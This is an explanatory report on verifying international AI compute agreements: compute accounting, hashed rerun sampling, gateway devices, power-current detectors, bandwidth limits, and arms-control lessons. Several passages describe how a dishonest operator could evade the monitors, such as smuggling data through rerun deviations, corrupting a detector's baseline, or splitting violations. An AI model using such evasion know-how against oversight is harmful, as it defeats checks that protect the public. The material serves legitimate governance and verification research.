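Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If this continues, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 10²⁶ in two years. An agreement would have to lower its limit to match, and a site with 10,000 H100s could then exceed it in 130 days instead of 3.2 years. Progress could be even faster if AI takes over more of the research.

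New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those of the year before. Together, the two trends cut the electricity needed for a given capability by a factor of nearly five a year. Work that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need only a 10-megawatt site in about 18 months.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Ansari notes that the compute behind leading models has been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the leading developers, but the threshold has to fall if the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

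Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to slow the erosion of chip controls. But inspectors would then have to verify what researchers are working on, which counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary. Governments could also limit chip production, which is easier to check. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to study the newest systems and prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

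Training thresholds also don't cover the large amount of compute that developers use to run models after training them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this use separately from research and training. A state with a capable model could run many copies of it on undeclared chips, perhaps to do AI research, without starting a banned training run. If the danger comes from a small model whose weights are public, a laptop may be enough to run it, so a register of AI chips will not help.

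Limiting computing capacity rather than the size of training runs, as the 16-H100 rule does, would cover both training and running models on large clusters. The two proposals with the loosest training limits, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, also regulate clusters by speed, starting at about 100 H100s in the first and 1,000 in the second. Satellites cannot reliably find sites of either size.

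## Checking what a declared data center has run

A register can show that a data center holds 10,000 AI chips, but not whether they are running an approved model for customers or training a banned one. An inspector who walks between the racks learns almost nothing about the computation either. The operator could show what the chips have run by handing over its records, but these contain its model weights, code and customers' data, which it would not give to a rival. The verifier therefore needs a way to check the computation without seeing this information.

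Researchers use "prover" for the party that must show it complies and "verifier" for the party that checks. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both. The verifier has to assume that a company and its government may cheat together, so "prover" here means the company and its government.

### Three claims about one site

Baker and colleagues divide the task into goals, for sites that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Apart from searching for undeclared data centers, a verifier has to confirm three claims:

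- **The prover did the work it declared.** It might report that its chips were answering customers when they were training a model.
- **The declared work meets the rules.** A prover can report a model honestly and hope nobody notices that the model never passed a required safety test.
- **The declared work accounts for all the site's computing.** Every report can be true while some of the chips do work that appears in no report.

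The verifier can check the last claim with arithmetic, which researchers call compute accounting. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for 95% of those hours, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At half of peak speed, that is enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest limit among the main proposals, but only about an eighth of what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. The prover could save a partly trained model and continue the next month, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained time across months. After eight months, this site would have had enough for the larger run.

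A prover could also split a violation, hiding part of it in false reports and part in unreported work. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at perhaps half the limit for the whole violation. They also point out that a verifier can confirm a model scored below a limit on a test, but not that the limit keeps anyone safe.

### One request, from the chip to the verdict

A check on declared work could start with a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of a record. Anyone with the record can compute its hash, but it is practically impossible to work back from the hash to the record, or to find a different record with the same hash. A prover that hands over a hash therefore commits to a record without revealing it.

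In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya follows one customer's request through a system built on this idea.

1. The request reaches the data center, and the chips answer it. A network tap, which is a device that copies the data passing along a cable, computes hashes of everything that goes in or out. It does not distinguish one customer's data from another's.
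2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. The prover gets an identical copy and recomputes the hashes from its own records, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. Both sides note when the hashes arrived.
3. The prover keeps the original records. It also writes a declaration of what each group of hashes covers, such as one answer from a particular approved model.
4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice along a one-way link.
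5. The prover enters the records behind those hashes into an isolated computer system inside the data center. Both sides have secured this system, and each has its own trusted computer there. The two computers hash the records again and compare the results with the hashes on file.
6. Each computer reruns the work with the declared model and settings to see whether the same answer comes out. It also checks the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
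7. The two computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both sides and nothing else leaves. When all is well, the verdict need only list the hashes that passed.

The procedure depends on the prover committing to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so that it can't alter only those. The verifier can also return to old hashes with better software, so a cheater would have to guess in advance what that software will be able to detect.

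A check can end early in three ways. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed. If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the two computers produce different results, the system releases no verdict, which also calls for an investigation.

Cankaya leaves open how such an investigation would work, although the system depends on it. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and spoil a rerun. If the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses every fault, a cheater can pass off violations as malfunctions. The two sides would first need to test the system to learn how often honest work fails, and they would need to agree on how far an investigation may go.

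A similar method could cover training. The prover would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used between saves. The verifier would pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at its start and check whether the result matches the next save. Ansari rates these methods, which researchers call proof-of-learning or proof-of-training, as plausible but still needing research and development.

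### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the original work, but the verifier can check a sample, as inspectors can with chips' serial numbers. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance that it picks at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching it, since 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ is about 0.96. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a site that produces a billion records a month needs about as many as one that produces a million.

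Large violations take far fewer checks to detect. The training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the example above would use about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the site's month. If the prover disguised it as ordinary work, and each record covered the same amount of computing, 76 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. A lower chance may be enough to deter violations. In Gan's model, 32% was enough, and about 390 checks would provide that even if only 0.1% of the records were false.

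These figures assume that a check always recognizes a false record. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of catching 0.1% misreporting, instead of 96%. Sampling also covers only work that left a record. A job that sends nothing out of the data center produces no hashes at the boundary for the verifier to pick, so sampling cannot replace compute accounting.

### When honest work fails the check

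Reruns are difficult mainly because a computer can do the same work twice and get slightly different results. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a chip keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

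A real chip keeps more digits, but it adds very many numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many customers it is serving. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the text after it may differ too.

A verifier that accepts only exact matches would therefore accuse honest provers, but if it accepts small deviations, a dishonest prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with good checks, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data center with 200,000 busy chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so in the worst case the prover could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

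Exact reruns would close most of this gap, and they are becoming practical. Many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. The prover would have to log all these settings, and the verifier would need the same kind of chip for the rerun, or software that imitates it exactly.

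Cankaya expects an international system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one rerun in a million failed to match, even though the operator had declared the work honestly, inspectors would have several unexplained mismatches to deal with every day.

### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

The network tap is another source of mistrust, because the prover will suspect that a tap built by the verifier leaks secrets, and the verifier will suspect that one built by the prover sends false hashes.

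Building one chip together would not solve this, because neither side could be sure what the factory had put into it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, and that this sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

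In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. All traffic between the data center and the outside world would pass through this device. Each side contributes its own processors and uses optical splitters to watch what the other side's processors send. The splitters divide the light in a fiber so that both sides receive the same signal. A simple splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

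The device first removes places where the prover could hide a message. Internet traffic travels in packets, and each packet carries some technical numbers whose exact values don't matter. The device replaces these with random ones. If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide its own messages in them, so both sides take part. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device then compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the prover commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other chose at random.

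The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the pauses between them cannot carry a code. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A processor belonging to the prover evens out the timing of the hashes before they leave, in case the verifier's equipment uses that timing to leak information.

The gateway only provides evidence of what went in and out of the data center. The reruns and the decision on whether the work met the rules happen elsewhere. The gateway does nothing about undeclared sites, and it does not restrict secret messages into the data center. It also relies on the data center having no other way to communicate, which guards, cameras and other sensors have to ensure.

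The gateway's most important limitation is that it makes the results of hidden work hard to get out but does not stop the work itself. It is a good defense against a prover that wants to train a secret model and use it elsewhere, since a model is a very large file. It is a weaker defense against one that runs secret experiments and needs only a short answer from each. Cankaya and colleagues say that, to deal with this, a verifier needs other evidence of how the chips are used.

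Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model, made from parts already on the market, to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They want security specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

### Six layers of evidence

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. In principle, verifiers could pursue all their goals with any single layer, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

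| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What software and data each chip used | The verifier has to trust the chip's design and maker | Basic versions are on sale, but probably not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Whether the data that chips exchange fits the declared work | Both sides have to vet the equipment, and the strongest versions need new hardware | Designs and early pilots |
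| Analog sensors with reruns | Whether power use and similar signals fit the declared work | Researchers have not solved how to interpret the signals reliably | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know about a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people can lie without detection | Could start with little preparation |
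| National intelligence | Evidence the prover did not choose to provide | Other countries can rarely check it | Already in use |

Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each catch a violation 30% of the time would together catch it 66% of the time. But network taps and power sensors may both depend on the same guards and locked rooms, so a prover that can get past those may defeat both layers at once. Staff and intelligence sources depend less on the equipment, so they remain valuable even after the technology improves.

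The three layers that depend on people are also the quickest to set up. They could reveal a false declaration that the equipment had failed to detect, because someone has to prepare and disguise the hidden work. Baker and colleagues recommend that whistleblower programs be confidential and cover only a narrow range of violations. They warn that better lie detectors could make interviews more useful but would be easy to abuse.

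### What chips can prove about themselves

Two features that some AI chips already have could support verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can keep a signed log of what the chip does. Confidential computing lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program they have all inspected. The chip keeps the data hidden from everyone and releases only the program's result. A verifier could use confidential computing to run a secret safety test on a secret model and learn only whether the model passed.

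The nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic have shown in a small demonstration that this can work between parties that cooperate. According to Lawfare, they ran a check with code that all of them could inspect first. Baker and colleagues say the pilot used confidential computing for AI safety evaluations. But these partners were not trying to break into each other's hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack current versions of confidential computing.

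Confidential computing on AI chips is also limited in scale. Ansari reported in April 2026 that it did not yet cover work spread over many chips, whereas developers train leading models on thousands. It is therefore better suited to running a test on a single chip than to proving how a company trained its largest model.

More ambitious designs would have each chip count its own operations or refuse unapproved work. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of these chips into use. If work began now, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be too late for the 2029 agreement in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, though not for its 2035 pause.

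Ansari thinks inspectors should require only that tampering leave traces, as nuclear inspectors do, not that it be impossible. This standard is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can visit and look for the traces. It also doesn't help if the factory built a flaw into the chip, because then nobody has to tamper with it afterward.

### Listening to the power supply

A verifier can learn something about a chip without trusting it by measuring the electric current it draws. Training and inference (running a finished model) draw current in different patterns. The prover controls the software on the chip but not a sensor clamped around its power cable.

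Earlier detectors learned from labeled examples of training and other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarizes two 2026 studies in which such detectors were right 97% and 98% of the time. Detection fell for some disguises that were not in those examples, to 43% for one disguise in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where an additional test brought it back to at least 98%.

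Kimpson tried a different method, which learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheater will disguise its training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip. During some of this time, the chip secretly switched between permitted inference and banned training, in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

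That result is excellent for a single chip, but if 10,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should cause. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test a prover that adjusts its disguise to the detector.

The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording. The detector then raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip performed that activity, so a verifier would notice the problem at once. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because, if the prover trains a model while the verifier records, the detector can learn to accept training and will later miss it without any outward sign. The verifier can test the alarm by running some known training, but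 Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

A current sensor also can't identify which model a chip is running or what the model is for. It can support a rule against training or help with compute accounting, but checking a rule that allows only approved models still requires reruns or something similar.

### Slow cables instead of close inspection

Some rules need little of this evidence if the hardware makes the banned work impractical. Chips that train a model together continually exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that answer customers mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it.

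Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second. Even at a wasteful 200 bytes per token, the group sends out only about 50 megabytes a second. If the group were training a 100-billion-parameter model jointly with others in the usual way, it might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. At 50 megabytes a second, each exchange would take more than an hour, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

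*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow, on AI chips and found that they distinguish training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype of such limits in 2026. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch that nobody replaced them, but they would not need to see any code, which makes this one of the least intrusive methods.

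Developers may find ways around the limit by using training methods that need less communication. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but a limit that works now might have to become stricter every year. Slow cables also don't stop a prover from running any model it already has, including a dangerous one.

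### What could start now

Governments could begin with physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable today, along with coarse monitoring of power use and the records cloud companies keep for billing. Software can also use such data to recognize training, and was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, though nobody had tried to fool it. The methods most useful for a treaty between rivals, such as chips that meter their own use and proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimated in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but argued that inspectors with more access could often make up for missing technology.

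*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Some would require only existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Most parts of Cankaya's system, for instance, are ordinary components, but nobody has shown that the combined system can withstand a hostile government.

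Engineers have started to build the pieces. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026:

- Amodo is making a pilot system for reruns on a rack of H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers when a rerun does not match exactly.
- The startup Lucid Computing is operating a testbed on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat the checks there, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

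Amodo gives no results for either project. A rack is also tiny compared with a data center of 100,000 chips, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration could be representative, because a larger site would mainly need more of the same equipment. The field is still small. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

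Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These targets favor taps and sensors, which engineers can add to existing data centers, over new chips. No one has yet installed such a system at full scale.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the technology is not the obstacle and that governments could agree to slow down now if they wanted to. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on.

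Inspectors can confirm that a data center has no power much more easily than they can confirm what a running one is doing. States could therefore verify a drastic pause with today's methods, but hospitals, companies and ordinary users would lose the services those data centers provide. As reruns, taps and sensors improve, an agreement could ban particular kinds of work and allow the rest, so both governments would have to give up much less to sign it.

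## How inspections expose secrets, and how exposure can be limited

Engineers design network taps and reruns to keep model weights from a rival, but inspections can reveal other secrets. An inspector counting the chips in a data center also learns its location, how well it is guarded and perhaps how much of it the military uses. A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections because a rival could use this information in an arms race or a war.

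### Two requirements that can conflict

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, leaves open why states don't give inspectors enough access to remove that fear.

In their model, states A and B bargain over something they both want. B may arm, and A wants to prevent this. Each round has four steps:

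1. A either acts against B or offers it a share of what they dispute. Acting could mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or building up A's own forces.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, conflict follows.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs money and may fail, in which case B has to try again.
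4. A may receive evidence that B has invested. This is more likely if B is open, because A then has more than its own spies and satellites to rely on.

By opening up, B can also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen its own. Without a deal, B therefore stays closed and arms. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B stays closed to keep A from learning how to fight it more effectively, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. They also find that the main results hold when both states can arm.

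In a deal, A makes B a better offer and B doesn't arm. The deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that A is likely enough to detect cheating that B won't try it. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that A doesn't learn so much that it would do better by turning on B. B meets the transparency requirement when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

- *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment in arms.
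- *λ* is the chance that the investment succeeds within a round, and *k* is its cost.
- *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished.
- *S* is what the two states save by having a deal.
- *δ* is the value of the next round relative to this one.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the benefits of the deal if its investment succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the investment fails but A detects it.

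Suppose, using invented figures, that the dispute is worth 1 a round and *δ* is 0.9, so all the rounds together are worth 10. An investment costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. B can expect 7 once it is armed but only 3 if A catches it, so *G* is 4. Without a deal, B would keep investing until it succeeded, at an average cost of 0.53, which a deal would save. The temptation is then 0.26, and A needs at least a 50% chance of detection. If A's spies and satellites provide only a 30% chance, B has to admit inspectors.

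But B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 3.3 to it. A deal can therefore leave A with at most 6.7. If inspections thorough enough for a 50% chance of detection also raise A's expected payoff from attacking B above 6.7, A would rather attack. Weaker inspections would be safe for B but would not convince A, so no deal is possible.

If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, and monitoring cost almost nothing to carry out, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In a real AI agreement, monitoring would cost money and expose secrets, but Gan's model of a paused race includes only the financial cost.

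### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programs also protected him. Anyone who inspected the palaces or the office could have learned things that would help his enemies kill him.

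Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to know, since Saddam planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended and the United States wanted to remove him anyway. They argue more convincingly that the obstruction was poor evidence of weapons.

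Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships through treaties without inspections. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because airliner factories could switch to making bombers and conscription gave a country trained men in reserve. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections would have revealed that it was unable to do so.

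During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count from space. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the two sides reached the SALT I agreement in 1972, a difference that Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then realized that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. It instead proposed giving inspectors access to only one missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, but not how the permitted missiles worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

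Inspectors also had a radiation detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test that would detect harmful outcomes in advance. AI does lack a test for harm, but the missile detector did not measure harm either. It only distinguished two types of missile, much as a current sensor can distinguish AI training from inference.

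Using inflation-adjusted figures from a dataset on national military capabilities, Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. This is good evidence that their cases matter. It does not mean that the trade-off caused that much spending, because states would have kept many weapons under any agreement and had other reasons not to sign one.

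They also suggest that satellites explain why arms control became more common in the late twentieth century. But Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Satellites improved throughout this period, so politics must explain much of the decline.

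### Three inspections or seven

Governments that accept inspections may still disagree about how many they need. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In 1961, Moscow rejected all visits as a way to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time. By early 1963, it was offering three a year, and Washington had reduced its demand to seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

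The Americans did have a rule, which was to inspect one in every five events that seismologists could not identify. The US negotiator Arthur Dean explained it to the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). But the number of inspections it required varied widely with the estimate of how many such events there were. The two lower estimates below come from the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

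| Estimate of unidentified events a year | Inspections under the rule |
|---|---|
| 100, the most the American rule allowed for | 20 |
| 60, the Soviet maximum | 12 |
| 40 to 50, an American estimate from February 1963 | 8 to 10 |
| 20 to 25, if other information explained half of those | 4 to 5 |

Neither three inspections nor seven would have guaranteed finding a secret test. If one of 50 suspicious events in a year was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 28% and 55%. Inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious events. Dean also thought that three inspections would in practice amount to one, because the United States would never dare to use up the last of them.

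Kuznetsov maintained that Dean had offered three inspections, and Dean denied it. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the two sides signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and it did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this result, since the treaty covered only what each side could monitor from outside.

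### Missiles, microbes and data centers

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. If it is low, inspectors need more access to find a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is high, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets.

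| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited or no inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

In the early 1960s, long-range missiles were not easy to distinguish from space rockets. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and were launched from well-known centers. The United States then stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize this change in the missiles, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasize better satellites. Both changes probably mattered, since a satellite can only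 photograph a visible difference.

Biological weapons are much harder to distinguish from civilian products. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no standing verification system. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator objected that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In effect, the United States was saying that the protocol failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

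The technology was not the only cause, and Daley also mentions disputes over biodefense and export controls. Industry uses chemicals widely too, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies on which states almost never agree, but they have in mind military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A large data center is easier to control than code. It is moderately distinguishable, because satellites can recognize the building but banned computation looks much like permitted computation from outside. It is also highly integrated, because one cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley therefore places these clusters between missiles and biology.

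Governments can partly choose how closely their AI data centers are integrated with other facilities. Scher and Thiergart recommend building them apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. The armed forces' own AI chips are harder to deal with, because inspecting them exposes military work, but a cheater will use any chips that inspectors may not see. The parties might exempt a fixed number of military chips, small enough that a violation using all of them would not matter.

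The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that Iran might not have accepted a deal with full access, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley argues that with AI, solving one of these problems can make another worse. The example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. It would warn each side of what the other was doing without capping either. Even so, the two could get caught in a loop:

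1. A state fears that its rival will learn too much from the monitoring data and restricts what it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

AI could speed up this loop. The same analysis of chip records that exposes a banned training run could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. A rival could learn more by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases. It could also store the records and analyze them years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what future systems might find in them.

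Daley doesn't estimate how strong any of these steps would be, and the INF talks moved in the opposite direction. When American officials considered having Soviet inspectors in their own factories, they asked for less access. Reciprocal inspections can therefore lead a government to demand less, provided it has comparable secrets to protect.

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that inspectors can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on a method, the parties would test how much secret information it reveals when inspectors use it repeatedly and combine the results with other data.

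The idea builds on what Vaynman, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls demonstrable control over information. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and can confiscate the notes afterward, but nobody can prove what the inspector remembers. Both sides can agree in advance on what a fixed camera will record and how sharply. Familiar and even outdated equipment helps because the host understands what it can do. AI tools are much worse in this respect, because a state would have to reveal how its own AI works to prove that the tool isn't spying.

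Nobody knows whether filterability is achievable against a hostile government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but verifying an entire agreement would involve many more tasks and a far more capable opponent.

### What cryptography can protect

Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. One is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. The friend holds them out of sight, either switches them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were switched. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million,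 so if you do get 20 right, your friend will be convinced that the colors differ but still won't know which ball is which color.

Proofs of this kind, together with devices such as the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, could limit what inspections reveal about model weights and code. They offer much less protection for secrets that can be conveyed with little data. Suppose inspectors confirm once a day whether a site is training a large declared model. Each answer is one bit, so a year of answers is 365 bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from the answers. But the answers would show when every training run started, paused and finished, and a rival could use this to judge how close the race was. Monthly answers would reveal less, but they might delay detection of a violation by up to a month, leaving the rival less time to respond.

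Some information cannot be kept from inspectors because it is the evidence they need. A register of AI chips has to list their locations, which a hostile state could use to choose data centers to bomb or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting the nuclear practice of checking building plans for hidden rooms, but those plans would also help an attacker. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. American intelligence already knew where the plants were, so the inspections may have added little to what it knew, but other governments will have noticed that inspected sites were later bombed. The danger from disclosure is smaller for large data centers that anyone can already find on commercial satellite images.

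Cryptography also cannot control what a rival learns from other sources. A proof might reveal only that a training run stayed under the limit, but a rival could still infer the run's purpose from the site's power consumption and the company's hiring. The parties can agree not to misuse the inspectors' data, but they will not stop their intelligence services from using other sources.

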